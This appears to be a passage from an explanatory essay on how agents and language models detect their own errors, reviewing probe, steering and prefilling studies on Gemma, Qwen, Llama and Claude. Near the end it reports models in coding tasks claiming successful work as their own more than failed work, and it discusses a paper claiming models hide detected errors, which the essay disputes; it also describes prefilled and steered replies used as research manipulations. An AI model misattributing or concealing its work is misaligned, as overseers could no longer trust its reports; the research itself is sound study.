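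Reward prediction errors still come closer than the pretraining loss to what Bickhard describes, because they depend on what happened after the program acted. Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague proposed in 1997 that certain dopamine cells in monkeys' brains signal similar errors. The cells fired more when juice arrived unexpectedly, and less than usual when expected juice didn't arrive. But a monkey presumably also expects the juice to come from a particular tube and to taste a particular way. It couldn't work out from a single number for reward which of these expectations was wrong.

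### A program that learned to touch before moving

Some researchers have built agents whose expectations are about the results of particular interactions. *An intrinsically-motivated schema mechanism to model and simulate emergent cognition* (Georgeon and Ritter, 2011) describes a program called Ernest that draws on the psychologist Jean Piaget, as Bickhard does. Ernest moves around a small grid with walls. It can turn, touch the square ahead or try to move forward. After each action it learns only which of two results occurred, not what the grid looks like or where it is.

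Georgeon and Ritter gave each result a fixed score:

| Action | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Move forward | moves | 5 |
| Move forward | bumps into a wall | −5 |
| Touch ahead | feels a wall | −1 |
| Touch ahead | feels an empty square | 0 |
| Turn | turns | −1 |

Ernest records which results have followed which, and how often. These counts are its expectations. To choose an action, it multiplies each count by the result's score and adds up the products for each action. At one point it had moved forward once in a similar context and bumped into a wall once, so the total for moving was 1 × 5 + 1 × (−5) = 0. It tried to move and hit a wall.

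Ernest also joins results that often occur together into longer routines. On its 72nd decision in one run, it selected a routine of touching a square, finding it empty, and then moving forward. It felt a wall instead, so it abandoned the move. It scored −1 for the touch, whereas bumping into the wall would have scored −5. After that, it always touched before moving.

An expectation can fail here without a bad outcome, as when the failed expectation saved Ernest from a collision. The failure also didn't depend on the program's own labels. Georgeon and Ritter had arbitrarily labelled feeling a wall a "success" and feeling an empty square a "failure", so an unexpected "success" interrupted the routine. In later designs of this type, according to LIRIS, the agent intends one interaction, finds out which one took place, and counts any difference as a failure.

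Over 100 runs, Ernest settled into a stable routine after an average of 72 decisions, with an average score of 1.92 per step. It averaged −0.93 without learning and −0.38 when it could learn only the simplest routines. It found the best routine, moving forward twice and then turning, in only 22 of the 100 runs. Georgeon and Ritter point out that Ernest has no way to check whether its routine is the best one. A routine that keeps producing the expected results gives Ernest no error to learn from, even if a better routine exists.

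Ernest satisfies the five steps fairly well. Its expectations are its own in the limited sense that nobody wrote them in, and different runs produced different ones. But the researchers chose its scores, and when they gave turning a positive score, Ernest learned to spin on the spot forever.

A more recent design separates expectations from scores more clearly. Gay, Suro and Jamont (2025), in *Interacting with Other Agents Without a-priori Knowledge*, simulated a shark hunting a fish. The shark learns to predict from its latest feedback whether each interaction will succeed or fail, with a confidence between −1 and 1, and adjusts the prediction after each attempt. When its confidence is low, it may try the interaction to find out what happens. The scores influence what the shark does but are not used to train the predictions. A prediction about whether the shark will manage to eat the fish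 can therefore be wrong regardless of the score for eating.

The fish swam as fast as the shark. When the researchers switched off the program's movement prediction, the shark chased the fish's current position and could catch the fish only when it stopped to feed. With movement prediction on, the shark headed for a point on the fish's future path and caught the fish before it reached its food, even though the shark lost sight of it on the way. This is good evidence that the shark used its expectations, but not that it revised them. Gay and colleagues reused predictions from earlier experiments and supplied the fish's preferences themselves. If the fish had changed course while out of sight, the shark couldn't have worked out a new meeting point.

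### Language models that use tools

A language model becomes an *agent* when a program carries out the commands the model writes and adds the results to the model's input. The model can then search the web, edit files or run code. Unlike in pretraining, the model chooses actions, and what it reads next depends on them.

An agent can react to a failure without detecting that its own expectation was wrong. If a command returns the message "file not found" and the agent looks in another folder, the computer has detected the problem. A result that is wrong only in light of what the agent expected is a better test. Suppose an agent counts 12 duplicate customer records, writes a command to delete them and receives the reply "1,204 records deleted". The database has reported a success, so an agent that stops to investigate has compared the result with its earlier count.

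An agent can choose plausible actions without being good at predicting their results. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Web Agents with World Models*, showed several language models a web page and an action, and asked which of two pages would follow. On average, the models did only slightly better than guessing, and worse than people. The researchers then trained a separate model to describe what an action would change on the page. Agents chose better when they could consult its predictions before acting. The models in the first test included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, so the test is weak evidence of how well current models predict.

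In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained agents on the consequences of their own actions. In one method, the model tried various actions and learned to predict the state that followed each. In another, it compared the results of its own choices with those of an expert's, wrote an explanation of why the expert's choice was better, and learned from the explanation. Both methods improved performance across eight environments without needing a reward.

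When a model learns to predict what follows its actions, the loss measures how far its prediction was from what the environment did, rather than from what a person wrote. In the Great Wall example, pretraining rewarded a model for matching a popular myth, but a website's response to a click doesn't depend on what most people believe about the button. This brings training much closer to Bickhard's idea of learning through interaction. However, the training program still compares the prediction with the result. An agent that succeeds more often after such training may just have learned to choose better actions, so the improvement doesn't show that the trained agent notices when a result goes against its expectation.

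After training, an agent could use its own text to compare what it expected with what happened. If it writes "this should delete 12 records" before running the command, that sentence is still there when the reply arrives. Researchers could test this by having agents state what they expect and then changing some of the replies, without adding an error message or anything else that looks strange on its own. For example, an agent that expected to delete 12 records could be told "1,204 records deleted". The best control would be to give the same reply to an agent that had counted 1,204 duplicates and expected to delete them all. If agents stop in 60 cases out of 100 when they expected 12, and in 5 out of 100 when they expected 1,204, they are responding to the mismatch. If they stop equally often either way, they may just be wary of large deletions.

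A mismatch wouldn't show the agent what had gone wrong, just as the failed push didn't show the robot. The agent might have miscounted the duplicates, written the wrong command or received a false report from the database. It should restore the missing records only if the command was wrong. But the agent can check further by counting the remaining records and rereading its command, whereas the corridor robot could only change 0.9 to 0.72.

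## Looking for an error signal inside a language model

An agent that expects to delete 12 records can compare that number with the number the database returns. A language model that answers a trivia question from memory gets no such feedback, so if it can tell that "Sydney" is the wrong capital for Australia, it must do so with the same weights that produced the answer.

### Doubting the most probable answer

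Suppose a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.4, "Canberra" 0.35 and "Melbourne" 0.25. With *greedy decoding*, always choosing the most probable token, it answers "Sydney". If it then checks this answer against the same three numbers, "Sydney" still comes first. By these numbers, "Sydney" is more likely to be wrong than right, but the other answers are even less likely to be right. If there are only two possible answers, the more probable one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so the check can't even show that the chosen answer is probably wrong.

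Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, describe the same limit in people. Suppose someone has to say whether a pattern is moving left or right, and all she has is an internal reading *x*. It averages +1 when the pattern moves right and −1 when it moves left, with a standard deviation of 1. If both directions are equally likely, then

probability of "right" = 1 / (1 + e^(−2*x*))

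A reading of 0.3 makes her answer "right" with a confidence of 0.65. If the reading were negative, "left" would be more likely and she would answer "left", so her confidence in her answer never falls below 0.5. Fleming and Daw call this a *first-order* model, because the same internal state determines both the choice and the confidence in it.

Suppose a second, independent reading of −0.8 arrives just after she answers. The two readings add up to −0.5, so her confidence that "right" was correct drops to 0.27, and she can tell she has probably made a mistake.

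In a *second-order* model, confidence comes from a partly separate process, which she uses to judge her own choice much as she might judge someone else's. In Fleming and Daw's simulations, she detects the most errors when this second process is accurate, and fewer as it becomes more correlated with the process behind her choice. If the two are identical, the model reduces to the first-order case. Independence alone isn't enough, because a coin toss is independent of her first reading but would not help her find her mistakes.

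A language model could evaluate its answer again after writing it. Suppose it is asked for the capital of Australia and answers "Sydney". It has no answer to assess while it is choosing the first word, but once "Sydney" is part of the text, later activations can combine it with the question. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, compare this to the difference between recall and recognition. Someone who can't recall the capital may still recognise that "Sydney" is wrong.

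### Asking a model to mark its own answers

Kumaran and colleagues, who mostly work at Google DeepMind, tested this with Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with 27 billion weights. They gave it 7,227 trivia questions in three stages:

1. The model gave a short answer without any reasoning, and chose one of ten descriptions of its confidence, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".
2. It read the question and its own answer again, and replied Y or N to say whether the answer was correct.
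3. It read all of this, including its verdict, and gave what it now believed to be the correct answer.

The researchers used greedy decoding throughout, so the model could not improve by randomly sampling a better answer. Its first answers were right 75.5% of the time. It endorsed 98% of the right answers but also 68% of the wrong ones.

To measure how well the model told right answers from wrong ones, Kumaran and colleagues used *d-prime*, written d′:

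d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The measure d′ shows how well a model distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, separately from its general tendency to say yes. A model that accepts 84% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones has a d′ of about 1, and so does a stricter model that accepts 50% of right answers and 16% of wrong ones. A model that accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a d′ of 0.

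For Gemma, the rounded percentages give a d′ of 2.05 − 0.47, or about 1.6, and the paper reports 1.67. The imaginary frog, which rejected 30 of 100 mistaken "fly" states and 5 of 100 correct ones, had a d′ of 1.12. Gemma therefore rejects wrong answers more often than right ones, as the frog did, but it misses most of its errors.

Gemma's tendency to say yes isn't necessarily a defect, because accepting an answer is the better choice when a model is usually right and its second evaluation is inconclusive. The tendency also depended on the answer. In a separate test, Kumaran and colleagues had another model write wrong answers to 1,929 of the questions. Gemma accepted 59% of its own wrong answers, 31% of plausible substitutes and 2% of unrelated ones. Its own mistakes are presumably hard to catch because they are the wrong answers it found most plausible.

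The verdict also affected what the model did next. When it had rejected a wrong answer, it gave a different one 97% of the time, compared with 27% when it had endorsed the wrong answer. Overall accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. However, the last stage did not forbid reasoning, and the model's final answers often included some, so part of the improvement may have come from that reasoning rather than from detecting an error. A control group of questions that went straight from the first answer to a second attempt would have helped to separate the two effects.

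### Reading the verdict in advance

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, suggested where to look for the second evaluation. The researchers blocked the flow of information between tokens and found that information about confidence passes from the answer to the first position after it. The model retrieves that information from there when asked how confident it is.

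In the verification stage, this position is a line break between the answer and the instruction to verify it. Gemma computes each token's activations only from the text up to that point, so the activations at the line break can reflect the question and the answer but not the instruction. Kumaran and colleagues trained a linear probe on these activations to predict whether the model would later output Y or N.

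They scored the probe by its *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the probe gives a higher rejection score to a randomly chosen answer that the model rejected than to a randomly chosen one that it accepted. For example, suppose two rejected answers score 0.9 and 0.4 and two accepted answers score 0.6 and 0.2. Three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, all but 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

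The most informative test used only the wrong answers. Across all the questions, a probe could do fairly well just by telling easy questions from hard ones, because the model accepted nearly every right answer. Among the wrong answers, it has to find out which errors the model will catch:

| What predicts the verdict on wrong answers | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence and token probabilities combined | 0.715 |
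| Probe on activations after the answer | 0.958 |

In another analysis of the wrong answers, token probabilities alone scored 0.481 at predicting whether the model would later reject its answer, no better than guessing, while stated confidence scored 0.737. This is good evidence against a first-order account.

The probe wasn't just picking up the wording. A classifier that used only the words and lengths of the questions and answers scored 0.564 at predicting the verdict across all questions.

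Kumaran and colleagues also claim, on weaker evidence, that the activations show whether the model has the knowledge to fix a mistake. Gemma changed 856 of its wrong answers, and about a third of the new answers were right. A probe predicted which ones with an AUROC of 0.614, compared with 0.475 for the model's stated confidence and other outputs. The probe scored 0.862 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. But a model that changes its answer there has only two labels left, so fixing a mistake is much easier than in trivia.

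### Removing the signal and putting it back

A probe can read information that a network never uses, like the dead-end wire in the engineer's device. Kumaran and colleagues therefore intervened on Gemma's activations, using 1,000 of the questions:

1. They ran the verification stage normally and saved the activations. In this sample, d′ was 1.17.
2. They ran it again, but replaced the numbers representing the answer's tokens with averages from other questions. The model had lost the information about which answer it was marking, and d′ fell to 0.09.
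3. They repeated the damaged run, but restored the saved activations at one position in one layer.

Restoring the activations at the line break, in layer 30 of 62, brought d′ back to 0.89, recovering about 74% of what the damage had removed. Restoring the last token of the answer worked best in earlier layers, and restoring the last token of the prompt in later ones. A probe could also read the verdict at two other positions after the line break, but restoring the activations there had no effect.

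In the opposite experiment, the researchers left the text intact and replaced the activations at one position with an average. Replacing only those at the line break changed almost nothing. At layer 27, replacing those at the last token of the answer left d′ at 0.82, and replacing those at both positions left it at 0.31. The model seems to store the relevant information in both places, which would explain why replacing the line break's activations had little effect unless the answer token's were replaced too.

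So the activations at the line break can drive error detection, but the model doesn't depend on them alone. It is less certain that they contribute an *evaluation* of the answer, because the restored activations may also carry information about what the answer was, and later layers could use that to evaluate it. The probe makes this less likely, since it could predict the verdict from the same activations. A more direct test would be to change only the part of the activations that the probe uses.

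Kumaran and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model from another developer. Qwen caught about half of its wrong answers. Damaging the answer lowered its d′ only from 1.44 to 0.83, possibly because the question alone showed how likely the model was to be wrong. Restoring the line break raised d′ to 1.25.

### What a probe learns from an answer key

The probe for Gemma's verdicts learned from labels that the model itself had supplied. Many other probes learn from an answer key. For a question about the capital of Australia, the two kinds of label would be:

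| Answer | Model's verdict | Label from the answer key | Label from the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Y | right | accepted |
| Canberra | N | right | rejected |
| Sydney | Y | wrong | accepted |
| Sydney | N | wrong | rejected |

The labels differ in the second and third rows. Cases in the third row are common, since Gemma endorsed about 1,200 wrong answers. A probe that perfectly predicted the answer key would flag all of them, while one that perfectly predicted Gemma's verdicts would flag none.

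This matters because a probe trained on an answer key can succeed even if the model never judges its answer. Similarly, a teacher may be able to tell from a pupil's hurried handwriting that the pupil is tired and likely to get a sum wrong, even if the pupil hasn't noticed a mistake. To show that the model judges its answer to be wrong, researchers need evidence that it does something with the answer, such as rejecting it.

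Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had models solve mathematics problems by writing out numbered steps. They then used an answer key to train a linear probe on 100 problems to predict, from the activations at the end of each solution, whether the final answer was wrong. For Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion weights, the probe scored about 0.95 on 200 new problems. But when the researchers asked the model to rate its confidence out of 5, its ratings averaged 4.55 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones.

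Yuan and colleagues conclude that models internally detect their errors and conceal them, but one of their examples shows why this doesn't follow. The model is asked how much milk a farmer collects in a week from 52 cows that each give 5 litres a day. It correctly works out that the cows give 260 litres a day, but then multiplies by 30 instead of 7. It rates its confidence as 5 out of 5, while the probe gives the solution an error score of 0.932. That score shows that the model's activations resemble those from other wrong solutions, but not that anything in the model treated 30 as a mistake. The mistake also isn't concealed, since anyone who reads the solution can see it.

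Yuan and colleagues trained a word-frequency classifier on the first step to test whether errors could be detected from the text. It scored 0.59, compared with 0.79 for a probe on the activations at that point. But a word-frequency classifier can't check arithmetic, so the text may have contained clues that it missed.

The score of 0.95 is also one of the better results. On the same kind of test, probes scored 0.74 on a Qwen model with 7 billion weights and 0.81 on a Llama model with 8 billion. Probes on Qwen models with 32 and 72 billion weights scored above 0.95, but only when the researchers trained and tested them on different parts of the original 100 problems. In another analysis of the 3-billion-weight model, which used 89 problems, the probe at the end of the solution scored 0.80.

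A probe could do well by recognising hard problems, without detecting any errors. Yuan and colleagues therefore compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the average error score was 0.48 for wrong solutions and 0.28 for right ones, so difficulty can't explain everything. However, only 18 problems had both right and wrong solutions. The difference was small in a 14-billion-parameter model, and a model trained for reasoning showed no reliable difference.

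### Detecting an error without repairing it

Yuan and colleagues then tried to use the signal to make two Qwen models, with 3 and 7 billion weights, reason better. They tried four methods:

- They shifted the activations away from the direction that the probe associated with errors. At most, accuracy rose from 53% to 56% in the smaller model and from 60% to 64% in the larger one. The strongest shift lowered the smaller model's accuracy to 47%.
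- They generated up to 12 solutions to each problem and chose the one with the lowest error score. With 12 solutions, the smaller model was right 62% of the time, compared with 75% when they chose the most common answer.
- They asked the model to review and revise its solution. Accuracy fell by 3 percentage points in both models. When they used the answer key to revise only the wrong solutions, it rose by 1 point.
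- They copied activations from a correct solution into a new attempt. For the smaller model, accuracy fell from 65% to 35%, and blending the two sets of activations equally reduced it to 0%.

In one exception among further tests, subtracting the error direction raised the larger model's accuracy from 33% to 47% on problems it solved only some of the time. The same change did not help the smaller model.

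Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", meaning that it can indicate an error in reasoning but can't correct it. They may be right about correction, but the signal may still cause a model to reject its answer.

Kumaran and colleagues found that certain activations can drive the model's verdict on an answer. Yuan and colleagues found that editing activations mostly doesn't produce better answers. Both findings could be true of the same model, since even Gemma usually failed to replace a rejected answer with a correct one. The two groups used different models and tasks, and neither ran the other's main test, so it is unclear whether they studied the same signal.

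Two of the four failures have other likely explanations. Choosing among 12 solutions tests how well the probe ranks attempts at the same problem, not whether the signal causes anything. The smaller model produced at least one correct solution among its 12 for 88% of the problems. The probe should have chosen correctly much more often than 62% of the time if it could rank solutions to a single problem as well as it ranked solutions to different problems. Much of its original success probably came from recognising which problems the model tends to get wrong.

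Copying activations between solutions may have broken the computation, because the two texts contain different steps in different places. Kumaran and colleagues avoided this problem by restoring activations from a run on the same text. A better test of Yuan's signal would be to shift activations along the error direction and see whether the model's stated confidence changes.

### Errors that researchers planted

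In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) used a third source of labels. They wrote arithmetic problems with two to four steps, planted a wrong result in some of the earlier steps, such as 6 for 3 × 3, and had language models continue from there. They then trained a probe to distinguish texts with a planted error from texts without one. The labels therefore recorded whether the researchers had planted an error, not whether the model had judged something to be wrong.

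The probes scored above 0.98 across five model setups with 3 to 8 billion weights, and above 0.91 on a type of error they hadn't been trained on. But the same probes scored between 0.47 and 0.53, about the same as guessing, at predicting whether a planted error would make the final answer wrong. Goel and colleagues also asked the models to rate their confidence. The ratings clustered at the two ends of the scale, and answers with the highest and lowest ratings were wrong about equally often.

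These probes may have detected something much simpler than an error. When Goel and colleagues averaged over all the tokens in a text, a probe already scored about 0.91 at layer 0, before the network had done any processing. The average at that layer contains only information about which tokens are in the text, so the planted results must have changed the mix of numbers and words enough for a probe to detect. Later layers raised the score, and the tests on new types of error suggest that those layers added more general information, but a score of 0.98 overstates how much the network's processing contributed.

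The failure to predict wrong answers is also hard to interpret. In their ordinary mode, the models solved only 23% to 31% of the problems even without a planted error, so an error had relatively few right answers to spoil. When the researchers had a model redo the corrupted step, the probe flagged an error much less often, but accuracy didn't rise to match. Goel and colleagues accept that they have shown what a probe can read, but not what the models use.

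### Standing by an answer and being right

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) describes a follow-up to the trivia experiment that compared a model's verdict with the answer key on the same activations. Neither Yuan's study nor Goel's did this. A model first answered a question and rated its confidence. Later it had to decide whether to show the answer to an imaginary user or say "I don't know". The first stage didn't mention this choice.

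Kumaran trained two probes on the activations of Gemma 4 31B, a newer Google model, from just after it answered. The probe predicting whether the model would stand by its answer scored about 0.94, while the probe predicting whether the answer was right scored only 0.66. Shifting these activations in a direction associated with stated confidence also changed how often the model stood by its answers. As in the trivia experiment, the activations could influence a judgement about an answer without necessarily improving the answer.

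The models' stated confidence showed the same pattern. Across eight models, including four trained for reasoning, stated confidence predicted the later decision better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC. Kumaran then removed the part of stated confidence explained by token probabilities. In four models without extended reasoning, the remainder still predicted the decision, with a median score of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance.

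This complicates the second-order account of error detection. The models have an evaluation that is partly independent of the probabilities behind their answers, but in these tests the independent part seems to carry little information about whether the answers are correct. It may reflect something like a general willingness to commit to an answer. Similarly, a frog might spit out its catch mainly because it is full, and only occasionally because it has caught a pellet instead of an insect. It would still reject pellets somewhat more often than insects, just as the models declined to show wrong answers more often than right ones, but most of the variation in what it rejected would be unrelated to mistakes.

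The trivia experiment doesn't settle how much of Gemma's verdict was of this kind. The d′ of 1.67 shows that the verdict depended on whether the answer was right, and the verdict's independence from token probabilities shows that it had another source. Neither result shows how much that source improved the model's ability to spot errors. Researchers could find out by taking answers the model gave with equal probability and checking whether the ones it rejected were more often wrong.

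These findings also may not extend to other models or tasks. Researchers need access to a model's activations for this work, so all the probes were on models with downloadable weights, the largest of which had 72 billion parameters. The experiments that changed activations used models with 31 billion or fewer, and may not represent the most capable current systems. The tasks were short questions, sentence comparisons and school-style mathematics, with samples ranging from 18 problems in Yuan's comparison of solutions to thousands of trivia questions. A probe trained on one task also doesn't always work on another. When Kumaran and colleagues trained a probe on Gemma's verdicts about trivia and tested it on sentence comparisons, it scored 0.587, but a probe trained on sentence comparisons scored 0.934 on trivia.

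In the trivia experiment, the model also gave its verdict only because the prompt asked for one. The activations that predicted the verdict came before the request, so the model may evaluate the answer whether or not anyone asks. But a person who asks a chatbot for the capital of Australia doesn't usually then ask for a Y or N verdict, so the model might have the information it needs to reject "Sydney" and never use it.

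## Checking whether the model corrects errors as its own

Putting the same mistake in two places is one way to test whether a model uses what it knows. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) gave language models questions such as "What is the answer of 1 + 1?" and a wrong answer, "The answer is 3." In one condition, the wrong answer was part of the user's message. In the other, Tsui placed it at the start of the model's reply, as if the model had written it, and let the model continue. Researchers call this *prefilling*. In Tsui's example, the model corrects the user's error, but when the same error is in its own reply, it stops without correcting it.

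A model that corrects the user's mistake clearly has the knowledge to correct the same mistake in its own reply. Tsui calls the shortfall the *self-correction blind spot*:

blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in the model's reply) / (share corrected in the user's message)

A model that corrects 80% of the mistakes in the user's message and 20% of the same mistakes in its own reply has a blind spot of 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. If it corrects both at the same rate, the blind spot is 0. A mistake counts as corrected if the model reaches the right final answer.

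Tsui used 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics problems with planted reasoning errors, and 448 problems with errors that language models had made on their own. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models not trained for reasoning, and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. In a test on logic puzzles and keeping track of objects, it averaged 62.8%.

### What "Wait" does

Tsui then added the word "Wait" after the mistake in the model's reply. This reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, which would lower a blind spot of 0.75 to about 0.08. "But" and "However" also helped, though less.

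Tsui attributes this to the models' training data, which contained few corrections. In several popular collections of examples for fine-tuning chatbots, the typical example contains no words like "Wait" or "Hmm". In two collections written by models trained for reasoning, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. A model trained mainly on polished answers will tend to continue an answer as though it had no mistakes to correct.

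To test this, Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included errors and corrections. The model's blind spot fell by 76.0%. More than 98% of the examples were not about mathematics, but the test problems were, so the model probably didn't improve just by learning more mathematics. On the school problems, the original model's blind spot was 0.971, so it corrected at most 2.9% of the mistakes in its own reply, while the fine-tuned model corrected 36.3%. The blind spot therefore can't have fallen only because the model got worse at correcting the user.

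However, every case in the benchmark contains a mistake. A model that rejected whatever came before "Wait" would do well even if it couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones. To rule this out, researchers would also have to add "Wait" after right answers and count how many the model abandons.

Tsui also looked for a difference inside two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights. He recorded their activations at the last token of each mistake, in both conditions, and averaged the differences. This gave a direction in activation space that marks whether the text belongs to the user or to the model. When Tsui shifted the activations towards the user's side, the models generally corrected more of the mistakes in their own replies. A random shift of the same size mostly had no such effect. With the strongest shift, Llama occasionally wrote the marker that opens a new reply before correcting the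 mistake, as if the text so far had come from a user. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the activations in this direction, so there seem to be at least two ways to trigger a correction.

### Planted mistakes and real ones

The mistakes in these tests were planted in the models' replies, not made by the models themselves. A model that would almost never write "1 + 1 = 3" is then responding to text very unlike its own. A model's real mistakes may be harder for it to catch than planted ones, since Gemma accepted its own wrong answers more readily than plausible substitutes in the trivia experiment.

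Tsui planted mistakes because a model that makes a real one may have failed to use what it knew, or may not have known any better. But he also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The formula is no use here, because he chose only uncorrected errors, so the share corrected in the model's own reply is always 0. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of the errors, so they had the knowledge to catch at least that many, but it is unclear whether they could have caught the rest. The 64.5% figure therefore doesn't estimate how often models in ordinary use overlook mistakes they could have corrected.

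The two conditions also differ in what the model has to do next. It begins a new reply after a user's message, but after a mistake in its own reply it has to continue a text that may already look finished. Tsui could not vary this separately from whose text the mistake appears to be, and he limits his claim to conversational role rather than authorship. That seems right, since the model did not write the mistake in either condition.

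### Three readings of a correction

When a model writes "Wait, that's wrong", it could be doing any of three things:

- It may be correcting text, and would have done the same whoever had written it.
- It may be correcting its own text, and responding differently because the text is its own.
- It may be correcting a departure from what it was about to say.

People correct errors in all of these ways. A proofreader corrects a wrong date in a stranger's article. An author who knows that she often confuses two kings checks her own chapter for that mistake. A passenger who says "Turn left. Sorry, right" has noticed that she didn't say the word she meant. She can notice this without a map, though the direction she meant may also be wrong.

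Only the passenger compares what she said with her own earlier state. If a model could do this, it would have a standard for its output that didn't come from an answer key. But a model that corrects text without making this comparison can behave the same way.

### Returning to the topic

A model can seem to detect a disturbance in its activations when it is only reading what it has written. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) disturbed models by *steering*, or adding a fixed pattern to a model's activations while it generates text. In one case, they asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate a probability while boosting a pattern associated with body positions. The model began to write about standing, sitting and lying. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability, although the steering was still on.

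Llama restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of 4,877 steered responses, compared with less than 1% for four smaller models. No model restarted in 7,892 responses without steering. One possible explanation is that Llama was detecting the steering itself.

A control experiment counts against this. McKenzie and colleagues took the off-topic openings that steering had produced, placed them at the start of new replies, and let Llama continue without steering. Llama restarted its answer in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% in matched runs with steering. When it restarted, it improved its answer about 95% of the time, compared with about half the time under steering. Off-topic text was therefore enough to prompt a correction, even with no steering to detect.

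It is less clear what kept the steered model on topic after it had restarted. In 447 cases, McKenzie and colleagues compared how relevant the rest of the answer was after three different openings, with steering on each time:

| Opening of the reply | Relevance of what followed |
|---|---|
| None | 8.7 |
| On-topic text of matching length | 30.4 |
| The model's own correction | 54.5 |

On-topic text accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest may depend on something in the activations, or the wording of a correction may help more than ordinary on-topic text does. For example, a sentence that dismisses body positions and returns to probability gives the model both a topic to avoid and a topic to discuss.

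McKenzie and colleagues also identified 26 features of the activations that differed between on-topic and off-topic answers. Switching these features off reduced the share of responses containing a restart from 7.4% to 5.5%. The features therefore contribute to restarts, but they could do so by responding to a mismatch between the visible text and the question.

### How reasoning models came to backtrack

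A *reasoning model* writes out its working, often at length, before it gives a final answer. It may try one method, write "Wait", and go back to try another. Developers can encourage this without writing any corrections themselves, using reinforcement learning:

1. The model makes many attempts at a problem whose answer is known.
2. A program checks the final answers and rewards the right ones.
3. Training makes the successful attempts more likely, including any false starts and corrections along the way.

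This procedure rewards the model only for ending with the right answer, not for noticing a mistake. Suppose a model gets 60 problems out of 100 right without backtracking. If backtracking corrects 20 of the wrong answers and makes 5 of the right ones wrong, the model gets 75 rewards, so training will favour backtracking. If it corrected only 5 and made 20 wrong, the model would get 45 rewards, and training would discourage it.

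Other models can learn the habit by imitation. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, fine-tuned two Llama models on 600,000 records of reasoning that contained corrections. According to Tsui, these two models' blind spots were on average 84.1% smaller than those of the models he compared them with. On two of the three sets of problems, the larger model did slightly better when the mistake was in its own reply than when it was in the user's message.

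Tsui's comparison of several models with their reasoning versions suggests what training added:

| Model | Accuracy with a mistake in its reply | After adding "Wait" | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |

Users can switch each of the two Qwen models between a reasoning mode and an ordinary one. The weights are the same in both modes, so extra knowledge can't explain why Qwen3-14B scored 84.3% in reasoning mode and 11.7% in ordinary mode. For these mistakes at least, training seems mainly to have taught models when to use an ability they already had.

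Training a model to write corrections doesn't always make its corrections better. McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on invented examples in which a reply goes off topic, admits it and recovers. Under steering, the fine-tuned model restarted more often, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed the same. The steering continued during the second attempts, which may have limited their quality. Still, the result is a reason not to count the word "Wait" as evidence that a model has detected anything.

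The reasoning models Tsui tested also backtracked from mistakes that he had planted, so they didn't need to have made a mistake themselves to correct it. In ordinary use, a reasoning model that backtracks is correcting its own text, but it might well have corrected the same text if someone else had written it.

### Telling its own text from other text

Models respond differently to text they have written. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had five models answer the same 20 prompts, then measured each model's *entropy* as it read all the answers. Entropy is low when a model gives one next token nearly all the probability and high when it spreads the probability over many. Every model had its lowest entropy when reading its own answers.

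This difference comes from training after pretraining. G. and Lindsey tracked OLMo 3 32B through its training stages. After pretraining alone, the model's own text had almost no effect on its entropy. After training on example answers, its own text lowered its entropy, but only when the text was in the model's turn. After training on preferences between answers, this happened outside the model's turn too, and reinforcement learning with checkable answers increased the effect.

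A model's familiarity with its own text wouldn't necessarily help it correct errors there. If its own mistakes are unsurprising to it, the model may be less likely to flag them, which would fit Gemma's tendency to accept its own wrong answers.

Newer models can also sometimes report that text in their replies is not their own. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between pairs such as independent and blockbuster games, and kept the questions that a model answered consistently. They then inserted text arguing for the opposite choice into the model's replies. Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on their position, and never disowned text it had written. It often returned to its usual choice without identifying the text as foreign. An unfamiliar style mainly affected whether models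 disowned the text, while an unfamiliar opinion mainly affected whether they returned to their usual choice.

In some coding tasks, models were also more likely to claim successful work as their own than failed work. That would make a model's claims about authorship a poor guide to whether it was correcting its own errors, since it would be most likely to disown the work that contained them.

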